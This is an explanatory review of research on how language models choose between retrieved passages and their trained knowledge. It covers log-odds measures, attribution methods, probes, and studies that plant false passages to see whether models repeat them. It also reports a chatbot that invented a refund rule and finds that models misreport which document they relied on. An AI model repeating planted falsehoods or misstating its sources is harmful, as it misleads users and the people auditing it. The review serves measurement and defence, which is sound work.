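# How language models weigh retrieved evidence against their own knowledge, and how that choice can be seen and controlled

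## What does a model choose between, and what would make the choice visible?

A language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. For each token, it computes how probable every possible continuation is, given the text so far. It does this using numbers called weights. Training on a very large body of text sets these weights and stores many facts in them. Researchers call these facts the model's parametric knowledge, or memory. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes this memory as often incomplete or outdated, and retraining a model to correct it is expensive.

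Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common remedy. When a question arrives, a search component fetches passages from a document collection or the web, and the software adds them to the model's input alongside the question. The model's weights don't change, but the answer can now come from memory, from the retrieved evidence in the input (the "context"), or from both.

Suppose someone asks such an assistant what year a bridge opened. Its memory supports 1932, but the retrieved passage gives 1937. This disagreement is called a knowledge conflict. The assistant replies with a single year, which usually doesn't show which source produced it.

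*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) uses a scheme from a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues that divides knowledge conflicts into three kinds. Context can conflict with memory, retrieved passages can conflict with each other (one gives 1937, another 1938), and memory can conflict with itself (the model answers 1932 to one phrasing of the question and 1933 to another). The conflict between context and memory matters most for the bridge, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) credits Longpre and colleagues with formalizing it in 2021.

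A model's "choice" between sources means which one controls its answer, memory or retrieved evidence, and to what degree. The term doesn't imply that the network compares the two and deliberates.

Which source a model should follow depends on the kind of fact and the task. An opening date is what Augenstein calls a static fact. It has one right value, so if memory and the passage disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The toll for crossing the bridge changes over time, so the model should normally follow a recent passage over an old memory. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news article, where a summary should stick to the text but a critique of the article's objectivity may need outside knowledge. Because no single balance between memory and the passage is right for every case, it is useful to be able to see and adjust that balance.

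### Three decisions in a RAG system

Before the assistant answers with a year, the system has determined whether to search, which retrieved passages to keep, and how much weight to give them relative to the model's own knowledge.

A system can decide whether to search by estimating whether the model could answer from memory alone, which is called self-answerability. Developers have used a fact's popularity as a rough guide, on the theory that a model has seen a famous bridge's date many times in training. Developers can also use filters to choose which passages to keep. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Corrective RAG, in which an evaluator sorts the retrieved text into correct, ambiguous and incorrect before the model starts writing.

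A developer can record both the searching and the filtering by logging the search query and listing the passages that went into the prompt. The weighting leaves no such record because it happens inside the network as the model produces its answer. A log can show that the 1937 passage was in the prompt, but not whether it had any effect. What follows is mainly about this missing record. Searching and filtering matter here mostly because they determine which passages the model can weigh. A passage that the filter removes has a weight of zero, and no later adjustment can restore it.

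### What the answer leaves open

It is tempting to read the source choice off the answer. If the assistant prints 1937, surely it followed the passage?

By Jeripity Venkata's count, several recent commercial models follow a lone false passage almost every time. If a bridge opened in 1932 but a misprint in the retrieved passage says 1937, an assistant that answers 1937 is wrong even though it has reproduced its evidence faithfully. An assistant that answers 1932 is right, but it may have either noticed the conflict and rejected the passage or ignored the passage altogether, in which case it would also ignore a correct one. Chen and colleagues make this argument with a retrieved text claiming that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, and conclude that accuracy combines quite different behaviours into one score. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because it can come from an ordinary gap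 in knowledge or from context compliance, their term for retrieved evidence controlling the answer although it contradicts the model's memory.

When the sources agree, it is even harder to tell from the answer which one the assistant used. If the passage also gives 1932, the assistant prints 1932 whichever it uses. The sources probably do agree in most everyday use, since Augenstein reports that conflicts are rare in passages from real searches, compared with the artificial datasets used in much of the research.

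*Sufficient Context* (2024), a study of RAG systems, used an automatic rater to identify questions whose retrieved passages did not contain enough information for an answer. Models still answered 35–62% of these correctly. The study attributes most of this to memory, because the same models also answered many questions correctly without any passages. But some passages helped by filling a gap in what the model had learned, or by clearing up an ambiguity in the question without answering it. For example, a passage might mention the bridge's former name but no date. The model would supply the year from memory but might never have produced it without the passage, which makes the answer hard to attribute to either source alone.

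### The same question with and without the passage

A better way to find out what the passage did is to take it away. The developer puts the question $q$ to the model alone and notes the probability of each answer $a$, written $p(a\mid q)$. Then the developer puts the same question with the passage $c$ in the input and notes $p(a\mid q,c)$. For the bridge, the two runs might look like this:

| Answer | Without the passage | With the passage |
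|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 1937 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| any other year | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The left column is the closest thing to a reading of the model's memory. It shows a strong lean towards 1932 and a faint one towards 1937, rather than a single stored date.

A convenient summary of the change is the shift in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Without the passage, 1932 leads 1937 by 16 to 1. With it, 1937 leads by 2.8 to 1. In natural logarithms:

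$$\log\frac{0.70}{0.25}-\log\frac{0.05}{0.80}=1.03-(-2.77)=3.80$$

The passage raised the log-odds of its answer, 1937, over 1932 by about 3.8, which multiplies the odds by about 45.

Logarithms are harder to read than probabilities such as 0.05 and 0.70, but they are useful here because probabilities are limited to the range from 0 to 1, and subtracting them can hide large changes near those limits. If a passage raises an answer's probability from 0.98 to 0.998, the remaining doubt falls to a tenth of what it was, but the difference is only 0.018. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), a method for tracing answers back to parts of the prompt, rescales probabilities in a similar way because a quantity without upper and lower limits is easier to fit with a simple model.

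Log-odds also separate two things that the printed answer runs together, namely how firm the memory was and how hard the passage pushed. The starting point was −2.77, the push was 3.80, and the sum is above zero, so 1937 wins. Let memory be firmer, with 0.98 on 1932 and 0.001 on 1937, and the starting point drops to about −6.9. The same push of 3.8 then leaves 1932 ahead by about 22 to 1. Anyone who saw only the two printed years would conclude that the model used the passage in one case and ignored it in the other, although the passage did equal work in both. (This is bookkeeping. Nothing guarantees that a real passage pushes equally hard against a firm memory and a weak one.)

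The comparison has a short history. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed a persuasion score for a passage, which measures how far the whole distribution of answers moves:

$$\sum_a p(a\mid q,c)\,\log\frac{p(a\mid q,c)}{p(a\mid q)}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For the bridge, it is about 1.5 if all other years count as one answer. Du and colleagues call the average score over many passages about the same bridge the question's susceptibility, meaning how easily any text can sway the model's answer to it. But the persuasion score is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a passage pulls the model towards 1937 or confirms 1932.

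Nguyen and colleagues fixed this with a score that measures how much a passage raises the probability of a chosen target answer. In its simplest form, the score is the target's probability with the passage minus its probability without it, here 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. They tested it on 500 questions about official languages, each with a passage that contradicted the truth, and found cases in which the passage made its answer considerably more probable but not the top answer. In the bridge example, this would happen if the passage left 1932 at 0.50 and 1937 at 0.40. The assistant would still print 1932, but the log-odds would have moved by 2.5 toward 1937, and a small further shift would change the answer.

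Several things can spoil the comparison, and a developer who uses it has to watch for them.

Jeripity Venkata cites work by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which six models dropped the remembered answer in over 60% of cases when the prompt included a passage, whether or not it was relevant. So part of the 3.8 may have nothing to do with the date in the passage. A third run with an unrelated text of similar length would show how much. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) uses a tighter control. It keeps a false claim fixed and varies only its presentation, so that the prompt contains either "The grass is definitely purple" or a report of an unverified rumor that it is. Any difference between those two runs comes from the stated authority of the claim.

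Passages can also be redundant. If two passages both give 1937, removing one changes almost nothing, so each looks useless when judged alone. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, therefore take the passages that a method ranks highest and measure how much accuracy they recover by themselves and how much is lost without them.

Du and colleagues approximated the answer distribution by the probabilities of the next token. If a model splits years into several tokens, 1932 and 1937 may begin with the same token, and this approximation would miss the conflict between them. Nguyen and colleagues describe a more careful procedure, which lists the candidate answers and computes the probability of each complete string.

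### Cause and agreement

The comparison tests what the passage caused. A footnote or citation usually shows only whether the source agrees with the answer, which is easier to establish. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named these two ideas. Corroborative attribution finds a source that supports a statement, while contributive attribution finds a source that influenced the model in producing it. They observe that if a different model had written the same sentence, the corroborating sources would be the same, so those sources cannot reveal how this particular model arrived at it.

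Worledge and colleagues focused on training documents and asked what a model would output if it had been trained without a given document. In an appendix, they suggested also asking what it would output without a given piece of text in the prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues based ContextCite on that second question. It removes random subsets of the sentences in the context, records how the probability of the original answer changes, and uses those changes to fit a score for each sentence.

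A passage can cause an answer without agreeing with it, and the reverse is also possible. If the passage gives 1937 and the assistant misreads it and prints 1973, the passage caused the answer, but no source supports it. If memory alone would have produced 1932 and the passage also gives 1932, the passage is a good citation but changed little. Cohen-Wang and colleagues don't want an answer from memory to be attributed to any part of the context.

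The most serious limit on the with-and-without comparison is that it cannot show whether the model used a passage that agrees with its memory. Suppose the agreeing passage raises the probability of 1932 from 0.80 to 0.97. Removing it lowers the log-probability of the answer by 0.19, whereas removing the 1937 passage in the conflict case lowers the log-probability of 1937 by 2.64. The smaller drop could mean that the passage played no part in the answer, or that the model used it but would have answered from memory without it. Removing the passage cannot distinguish these because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

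Trinh and colleagues tested how much this matters. They trained models further on one set of cybersecurity texts and held another set back, then built prompts that mixed three segments from each set per question. Four attribution methods, including ContextCite, had to separate the segments the model had already learned from those that were new to it. The best method scored 0.52, where guessing would score 0.5. The test's labels record whether a text had appeared in training, but not necessarily which source produced the answer, because the learned segments were also in the prompt and the model could have drawn on them there.

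The methods also ranked the same segments differently before and after the extra training, with an agreement of only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure. The scores could also be considered correct measures of how much difference each passage makes, because a passage does make less difference once the model has memorized its content. Either way, a low score doesn't prove that a passage was irrelevant.

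Completing the experiment would require removing the model's memory, which is hard to do for a real bridge. Researchers approximate this by asking about invented entities, by adding knowledge through extra training as Trinh and colleagues did, or by constructing prompts in which only one source is available. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) used the last method in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. They first tested whether a model could recall a name unaided. They deleted the name from the passage if it could, so that the answer had to come from memory, and left the name in otherwise.

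### Four tests for a signal

Comparing a model's answers with and without the retrieved evidence takes extra computation and misses some cases, so researchers have proposed many other signals of which source the model used, including readings from inside the network, written explanations, scores and warnings. We can identify the useful signals by asking four questions.

A signal that can be read from a network's activity may have little effect on which source the model uses. Shih and colleagues looked for an internal direction, a pattern across the network's activity, that separates claims presented with high authority from claims presented with low authority. On questions about US states and about countries, they found one that separated them almost perfectly. However, pushing the activity along that direction at any one layer changed the rate of following the context by less than 4 percentage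 points. This result may understate the direction's influence, because swaps at several layers together had much larger effects in a related experiment of theirs. Still, a monitor that reads this direction could report a claim's authority with near-perfect accuracy and be a poor guide to which source the model used.

We can test a signal by changing it and checking whether the answer changes as expected. For the bridge, turning the signal towards memory should make 1932 more probable, not merely produce some third year. In their experiment on the colours of things, Shih and colleagues added an authority direction to prompts with a weakly worded false claim, and one model's rate of following the claim rose from 0.14 to 0.76. This shows that the direction can control the model's behaviour, but not that the undisturbed model uses it, since a strong enough intervention can work through paths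 the model never uses by itself. So they also swapped naturally occurring values between strongly and weakly worded prompts. They scored the effect as a percentage of the gap in behaviour between the two wordings. The swaps scored 30% to 68%, depending on the model, while random swaps had almost no effect. The score adds the effects of swapping both ways, so a complete exchange would score 200%, and an average single swap in the best model moved behaviour by about a third of the gap. The direction therefore explains part of the natural choice but leaves much of it unexplained.

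An account of the model's choice should be one its reader can understand. An engineer can work with a log-odds shift of 3.8, but someone planning a visit to the bridge would be better served by a sentence such as "this date comes from the passage and contradicts what the model learned in training". A fluent account, however, may have no connection with what happened in the network. Chen and colleagues, who had models write out how they resolved a conflict, insist that such a trace be tested before anyone relies on it, by corrupting the trace and checking whether the answer changes. Numbers can also mislead. Trinh and colleagues describe a passage of software documentation that correctly supports an answer but can still get a low score because the model had already learned its content. A system that drops low-scoring passages would discard evidence that a reader needs to check the answer.

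A signal learned on one dataset may not work on another. The authority direction that Shih and colleagues learned from questions about colours closed only 9% of the gap on questions about what objects are made of, against 57% for a direction learned on the materials questions themselves. A signal may also partly reflect how the prompts are worded. Brink and colleagues tested whether a classifier could predict the source from the text of their prompts alone, without the model's internal activity. It scored about 0.65 to 0.67 on a measure where 1 is perfect, so the phrasing was partly predictive of the source, and a signal trained on such data may partly have learned phrasing. Artificial datasets also contain far more conflicts than real searches return, so a good result on invented contradictions is weak evidence of how often the signal would raise false alarms on ordinary documents.

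### Who is looking

A developer who holds the weights can do everything described so far: compute the probabilities exactly, read the internal activity, and alter it to see how the answer changes. Outsiders can do the same with open-weight models. But Augenstein warns that tracing a prediction back through the parameters takes a lot of computation, and that shortcuts which examine only some of the parameters can give unintuitive or contradictory results. This developer most needs a signal that takes little enough computation to run on every question, and a control that does not damage answers where the sources agree.

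Many developers have only an API, a paid connection that takes in text and sends text back. Where it returns no probabilities, they can estimate them by repetition. A developer could ask about the bridge 100 times without the passage and 100 times with it, leaving the sampling random so that answers turn up in proportion to their probability. If the counts match the table, the estimated shift is 3.8, give or take about 1. The uncertainty comes mainly from the five lonely answers of 1937 in the runs without the passage. Two hundred calls for one question is acceptable in an audit and hopeless in a live service. (Models that write out their reasoning before they answer call for sampling even when the weights are at hand, because the probability of the year depends on the reasoning before it.)

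A method that needs only one prompt is to ask the model for both the passage's answer and its own. Chen and colleagues do this, but they acknowledge that the model gives its own answer with the passage already in the input. A model that would have answered 1932 without the passage may therefore report the passage's date, 1937, as its own answer.

The end user sees only an answer and perhaps a citation, and can't inspect the model's weights or compare repeated runs. Brink and colleagues describe a traveller who asked Air Canada's chatbot about a reduced fare for a funeral and was told he had 90 days to claim it. No such rule existed. The airline refused the refund, and he won his case against it. Neither he nor the airline could see where the 90 days had come from. If the answer had been marked as unsupported by any policy document, both would have had a reason to check it.

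Even a reliable indication of the source is of limited use to such a user. Brink and colleagues found that answers drawn from the wrong source had error rates up to 70% higher, but that answers drawn from the right source could still be wrong. A visitor who learns that 1937 came from the passage knows which page to check, but the date there may be a misprint.

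## What do tests from the outside show about how models weigh evidence?

A researcher with only API access can easily plant thousands of misprints like the bridge's 1937 date, vary the size of the error or the words around it, and count how often a model repeats it.

### Altering a passage by degrees

In *ClashEval*, an early experiment of this kind, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses, Olympic records and the years of events, each with a passage that contained the answer. They then altered the answer in the passage by varying amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and made names increasingly silly, so that Bob Green became Rob Greene, then Bilgorn Grevalle, then Blob Lawnface. Six models answered the questions with and without these passages.

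When its unaided answer was right and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o switched to the passage's answer 61% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus. The paper's headline claim, that models override their own correct knowledge in over 60% of cases, holds for only two of the six models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. When the passage was right and the unaided answer was wrong, both GPT-4o and Claude Opus followed the passage about 90% of the time, so Claude Opus wasn't simply ignoring passages.

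The models adopted altered answers less often when the alterations were larger. Without a passage, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a drug for agitation. It adopted 45 mg from one altered passage but kept its answer of 20 mg when another gave 300 mg.

Wu and colleagues also measured the effect of a model's confidence, defined as the average probability of the tokens in its unaided answer, for the three models that provide these probabilities. Each rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the rate of following the passage by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. A model that is more confident in 1932 is therefore less likely to answer 1937, but even at the steepest slope, going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower the rate by only 45 points.

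They also tried using confidence to choose between the two answers. For each question, they ranked the probability of the unaided answer among all unaided answers, did the same for the passage-based answer among all passage-based answers, and kept whichever ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the model also kept a wrong answer despite a correct passage about four times as often as before.

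These rates don't describe everyday use, as Wu and colleagues warn. According to *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), 89% of ClashEval's records contain an altered passage. A developer who tuned a model to do well on that mix would probably make it too suspicious of ordinary documents.

### What later tests confirmed and changed

Jeripity Venkata tested three recent commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that they followed a single contradicting sentence 97.6–99.1% of the time, far more often than the models in ClashEval did. The sentences always named a plausible alternative, such as another film director, and never an absurd one like ClashEval's "Blob Lawnface", so the higher rate doesn't show that models have become easier to mislead.

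The effect of confidence was harder to find in this setting. Jeripity Venkata used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for the strength of a model's memory. In four of the five models tested, a single sentence overrode famous facts almost as often as obscure ones, though rates this close to 100% left little room for a difference. The effect appeared when the model first answered from memory and then saw the sentence as a new source that disagreed. Claude now followed the sentence 85% of the time and GPT-5.5 84%, and all five models followed it less often on famous facts. Llama 4 Maverick followed it on 85% of obscure facts and 54% of famous ones.

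Whether models adopt a false passage's answer also depends on how researchers construct the passage. Jeripity Venkata compares two older studies. In one, researchers had swapped a name in an existing text, so the rest of the text still pointed to the original answer, and models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. In the other, the false passages were fluent and consistent throughout, and models adopted the passage's answer about 96% of the time.

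Instructions can matter even more. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, gave six models the same false passages under different prompts. Their baseline prompt allowed both sources and asked for whichever answer the model believed correct. A second prompt asked the model to check the passage's reliability, and then either answer from the passage or decline. They used news events from before and after the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which their training data end. Two models adopted the planted answer at these rates:

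| Model and events | Baseline prompt | Checking prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, before the cutoff | 42.7% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.1, after the cutoff | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| o4-mini, before the cutoff | 33.9% | 87.0% |
| o4-mini, after the cutoff | 80.5% | 94.2% |

The baseline column supports ClashEval's finding about memory. Both models adopted far fewer false answers about events they could have learned about in training.

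In the checking column, models were easier to mislead about older events when the prompt told them to check the passage, but that prompt also told them to answer from it. Lai and Huang separated the two instructions on 902 recent questions. Models adopted more false answers when told to prioritize the passage without being told to check it, and adding the instruction to check reduced this in all five models tested. A prompt that instead warned of misleading passages and prioritized the model's own knowledge restored 82.5–98.9% of the correct answers that the checking prompt had displaced on older events, and it changed accuracy on true passages by less than one point.

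### When the user also makes a claim

In a chat, the user may also have an opinion ("I think it opened in 1937"). Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested how 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families weigh memory, a user's assertion and a document's assertion. The multiple-choice questions covered common sense and school mathematics, and each came in 13 versions: one with no assertion, four with a single right or wrong assertion from the user or a document, and eight with one from each, in both orders. Templates kept the wording similar, so the main differences were who made the claim and whether it was right.

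Li and colleagues summarized each source's influence as an odds ratio. For GPT-4o on the common-sense questions, a correct assertion in a document multiplied the odds of a right answer by 10.5, compared with no document, while a correct assertion from the user multiplied them by 7.9. Dividing the user's figure by the document's gives 0.75, and a result below 1 means the document had more influence. The result was below 1 in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and dataset. The average was 0.90, so the models favored documents only slightly on average.

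The effect was stronger in models that had gone through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the Llama family, the ratio fell from 1.19 before post-training to 0.85 after. But the ratio rose to 0.97 on one dataset and 0.99 on the other when the assertions included details from the question instead of only stating an answer. Retrieved passages normally contain such details, so the "document" label may matter little in practice.

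The study also reports that memory had 44% of the total influence on average, but this figure is harder to interpret because it comes from adding up odds ratios that aren't comparable. The ratio for memory compares right memories with wrong ones, whereas the ratios for users and documents compare a right assertion with no assertion.

When models answered wrongly on their own, they accepted a correct assertion 78–90% of the time on average, depending on the dataset and on who made the claim. But when they answered correctly on their own, they kept their answer after a wrong assertion only 31–41% of the time. On the common-sense questions, wrong assertions typically cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 160.

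Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on all 13 versions of their questions. It then kept a right answer against a wrong assertion 67% of the time, up from 18%, but accepted a correct assertion only 65% of the time, down from 92%. Part of the improvement therefore came from the model relying more on its memory, whether or not the assertion was right. But the gain was larger than the loss, so the model also got somewhat better at telling right assertions from wrong ones.

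Prompting had a smaller effect. In its reasoning mode, Qwen3-8B kept 45% of its right answers when given wrong assertions under a neutral prompt. When the prompt told it to use only its own knowledge, which should have made the assertions irrelevant, it kept only 57%.

### Groups of conflicting passages

Real searches usually return several passages. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to each ClashEval prompt, GPT-4o followed the altered passage in 38% of cases instead of 58%. But the extra text also lowered Claude Opus's accuracy with a correct passage from 94% to 84%.

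*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) examines what happens when such passages disagree. The study paired 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, with 15,058 paragraphs from Google searches, about nine per question. In one experiment, Naphade gave four models up to ten paragraphs that all opposed their unaided answer. The paragraphs either came from different documents or were all paraphrases of one.

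Paraphrases of a single document changed the answer more often than different documents did, in 69.8–76.5% of cases compared with 62.9–67.6%, depending on the model. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect in psychology, in which people rate statements as truer when they have heard them before. The advantage of repetition took a few paragraphs to appear. In Llama-3.1-70B, the first one or two paragraphs changed more answers when they came from different documents.

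But cleaner writing, and not just repetition, could account for some of the difference. A language model wrote the paraphrases, while the other paragraphs came straight from the web, and the study's automatic raters graded three quarters of the web paragraphs as weak evidence. One paragraph labelled as evidence against the benefits of diamond mining is just a bibliography entry. Naphade could test whether the writing matters by having the same language model rewrite each web paragraph once, so that both sets were equally polished.

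Repetition had less effect when the prompt already contained one paragraph on each side. Different documents then had more influence on Llama-3.1-70B than paraphrases did, although in smaller models paraphrases sometimes still had more. With one paragraph for and one against, Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the paragraph supporting it came first, which is a small effect compared with those of instructions in FutureBench.

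Naphade also concludes that larger models change their beliefs less, but the numbers behind this are inconsistent. The paper reports that reading the documents moved Llama-3.1-70B's probability of "yes" by 0.0074 on average, counting moves in both directions as positive. But the model's average probability of "yes" rose from 0.681 to 0.688, almost exactly the same amount, which suggests that the reported figure is a net change in which upward and downward moves cancelled out. The paper's trend line predicts a shift of about 0.12 for a model this large.

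### Invented conflicts and natural ones

Researchers invented most of the conflicts described so far. Augenstein reviews her group's work on which facts a passage can override and what makes models use real retrieved text.

The DynamicQA dataset compares facts that never change with facts that change over time or depend on one's viewpoint. Manipulated passages overrode the unchanging facts more easily. A user would want roughly the opposite for something like the bridge's toll. A fact's changeability also predicted resistance better than its popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found instead that popularity predicted resistance, while the number of edits to a fact's Wikidata entry did not. The two results may be compatible, because Jeripity Venkata used questions about things like directors and authors, where an edit rarely means that the fact has changed.

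Another dataset, DRUID, contains real claims and web evidence retrieved to check them. Models made more use of passages that resembled the question, came from fact-checking sites or appeared after the claim, and they were less faithful to long passages. References to outside sources made little difference. Augenstein suggests that models use fact-checking sites more because these sites write assertively and get to the point. But this explanation is uncertain, because Jeripity Venkata cites the same DRUID study as finding almost no correlation between how assertively real documents are worded and how much models use them.

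DRUID also showed that artificial datasets exaggerate how often a passage drives a model away from the answer the passage supports. Since real searches also return few conflicts, a developer can't use the error rate on an artificial test as an estimate of the everyday rate. Suppose one passage in fifty contradicts something the model has right, and the model follows such passages 61% of the time, as GPT-4o did in ClashEval. Then about 1.2% of its answers would be wrong for this reason. To find the real share of contradicting passages, a developer has to examine the documents that users' questions retrieve.

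### When a prompt changes the form of the answer

Tests that compare instructions can mislead. A prompt that asks for more or less reliance on the context may also change how the model formats its reply, and the format may affect the score that the scoring program gives.

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, encountered this problem when testing six models on 125 questions. The context came from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as short statements such as "bridge, opened in, 1932". A strict prompt told the models to use only these facts, put their answer on a line starting with "Answer:", and list their evidence. A permissive prompt also let them use their own knowledge and set no format.

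The scoring program searched for the "Answer:" line and scored how well its words matched the correct answer, from 0 to 1. If there was no such line, the program tried to extract the answer from the prose. In the bridge example, "Answer: 1932" and "As far as I know, it opened in 1932" are equally correct, but only the first is certain to get full marks.

When the context was correct, the permissive prompt scored 0.045 higher than the strict one with the fallback on and 0.039 lower with it off. Both differences were statistically significant, and both came from the same stored replies. All 76 replies that the fallback rescued came from the permissive prompt. Collecting more replies wouldn't show which prompt is better, because the same scoring problem would affect them.

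Canedo therefore doesn't report how much the strict instruction lowers performance. A fair test would use the same reply format under both prompts and first check that the scorer handles both kinds of reply equally well. It would also vary the demand for evidence separately, since that alone can change the answers. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by having models reply with a single letter. Lai and Huang avoided it by having another model judge the replies, and a second judge agreed with that model on 92% of a sample of 200.

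Comparing a model's answers with and without a passage can give the wrong result if the prompt also changes. Canedo first compared a strict prompt with facts to a freer prompt without them, and the facts seemed to lower scores by 0.338 on questions that needed four steps of reasoning. Canedo retracted this finding after using the strict prompt in both runs, where the facts raised scores by 0.147, although this gain wasn't significant with only 12 questions.

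So both runs need the same instructions, which must allow the model to use its memory. When Canedo told models to use only the supplied facts and then supplied none, they scored 0.035, compared with 0.299 when the prompt let them use their memory. The lower score measures how well the models follow the instruction, so a developer who used it to measure their memory would badly underestimate what they know.

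### From averages to a single answer

Outside tests are good for measuring how a model behaves on average and finding what changes that behaviour. Lai and Huang ran both of their prompts on the same older questions with the same false passages. With the checking prompt, o4-mini adopted the planted answer on 976 questions where it hadn't with the other prompt, and stopped adopting it on only 6. Such a lopsided change is hard to explain by anything other than the instruction.

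These averages don't show which source produced a particular answer. Under the baseline prompt, o4-mini answered 877 of the older questions correctly whether it was given the true passage or the false one. On 195 of them, the checking prompt made it adopt the false passage's answer but decline to answer when given the true passage. An overall rate of following passages would poorly predict the model's behavior on any of these 195. A rate measured on conflicts also doesn't apply when memory and the passage agree.

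Asking a model which document its answer depends on isn't reliable. Naphade had Llama-3.1-70B name the document whose removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right one on 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% for guessing among nine documents. Some of its choices may have been marked wrong only because documents were redundant. To find the source of one answer, researchers need evidence from the computation that produced it, and an API usually exposes only a few token probabilities.

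## Can the source of an answer be read from the model's internal activity?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record what it computes as it answers. Each layer of the model updates a list of a few thousand numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state. If hidden states differ consistently between answers from memory and answers from a passage, a small classifier, called a probe, can learn the difference and estimate the source of a new answer.

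### How to build a probe

A developer needs a set of answers whose source is already known. For each one, the developer runs the model, picks a token, such as the first token of the answer, and saves its hidden state $h$ with a label, 1 for memory or 0 for context. The probe then computes

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $w$ contains one weight for each number in $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The output $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer came from memory. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only $w$ and $b$, until $p$ is close to 1 on the memory examples and close to 0 on the context examples.

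The arithmetic is the same for a hidden state of two numbers. If $h=(2,-1)$, $w=(1.5,\,0.5)$ and $b=-0.5$, then $w \cdot h + b = 3 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 2$, and $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. The probe would classify this answer as coming from memory, with 88% confidence.

The developer then tests the probe on examples it did not see in training. A probe this simple can't compute much by itself, so a good score means the hidden states already separate the two groups along a single direction. But the probe will learn to use any difference between the groups, so most of the work goes into choosing the examples. If all the memory examples were about capital cities and all the context examples about villages, a probe could get a perfect score by detecting villages.

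### One source at a time

Brink and colleagues built the AttriWiki dataset so that the model had only one source for each answer. They started from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and picked up to three names from each passage. One passage describes the Battle of Evesham in 1265 and names the king, Henry III. To test whether a model could recall him unaided, they asked a direct question, wrote a dialogue in which one speaker has forgotten the king's name and another supplies it, and cut the passage off just before the name. If the model produced the name in any of these tests, they counted it as known.

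For known names, another language model deleted every mention of the name from the passage and added an unfinished sentence that the name would complete. For unknown names, it left the name in and deleted a different name, so that both kinds of passage had something missing. This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

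Brink and colleagues scored their probes by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two sources. Each F1 score combines the share of the probe's predictions of that source that are correct with the share of that source's cases that the probe identifies. The probes scored 0.95 to 0.96 at the last token of the name and slightly lower, but above 0.90, at the first token of the answer. The training and test examples came from different articles.

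The best probes combined all the layers. A probe that used only the final layer scored 7 to 11 points lower than one that learned a weighted average of the layers. Replacing the simple formula with a small neural network added only about a point. For the first token of the answer, the learned weights peaked at layer 16 of 32 in Llama, 19 of 32 in Mistral and 21 of 28 in Qwen. The first token is also more practical to probe, because it exists even when the answer is wrong or contains no recognizable name. Brink and colleagues used it for their further tests.

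Two classifiers that had only the text of the prompts scored 0.65 to 0.68, which suggests that vocabulary alone doesn't explain the probe's result. One used counts of words and word pairs, and the other used a summary of the first 128 tokens. But a person could do far better by checking whether the passage contains the missing name, since that is how the two groups differ. A language model's hidden states may well contain the result of such a check, so the probe could have learned to detect that the passage contained an answer without learning whether the model took its answer from there.

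### Could a shortcut explain the results?

Brink and colleagues ran several tests on question sets that the probe had not seen:

| Sources available to the model | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|
| A passage with the answer, for facts it could not recall (SQuAD) | Context in 92–99.6% of cases |
| Memory only, with no passage (WebQuestions) | Memory in 95.5–99.6% of cases |
| Memory, plus an unrelated passage | Memory in 92% of cases |
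| Both memory and a passage with the answer | Context in 87.1% of cases |

SQuAD is a reading-comprehension dataset, and WebQuestions is a set of factual questions. Here the correct verdict is always context for SQuAD and always memory for WebQuestions, so each score measures accuracy on only one kind of case. A probe that always chose context would score 100% on SQuAD and 0% on WebQuestions. A probe that chose context whenever the prompt contained a passage would score 100% on both, but it would fail with the unrelated passages. A probe that only detected whether the model knew the fact would have chosen memory in the last row.

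The four rows don't rule out the possibility that the probes follow the rule "choose context if the answer appears in the passage". Brink and colleagues tested for this with decoys, which were passages on another subject that contained the right answer word for word. The linear probe's accuracy fell to 72.4%, and the accuracy of the version with a small neural network fell to 54.1%, close to guessing. They conclude that the neural network had learned to detect repeated names, while the linear probe had learned something more robust.

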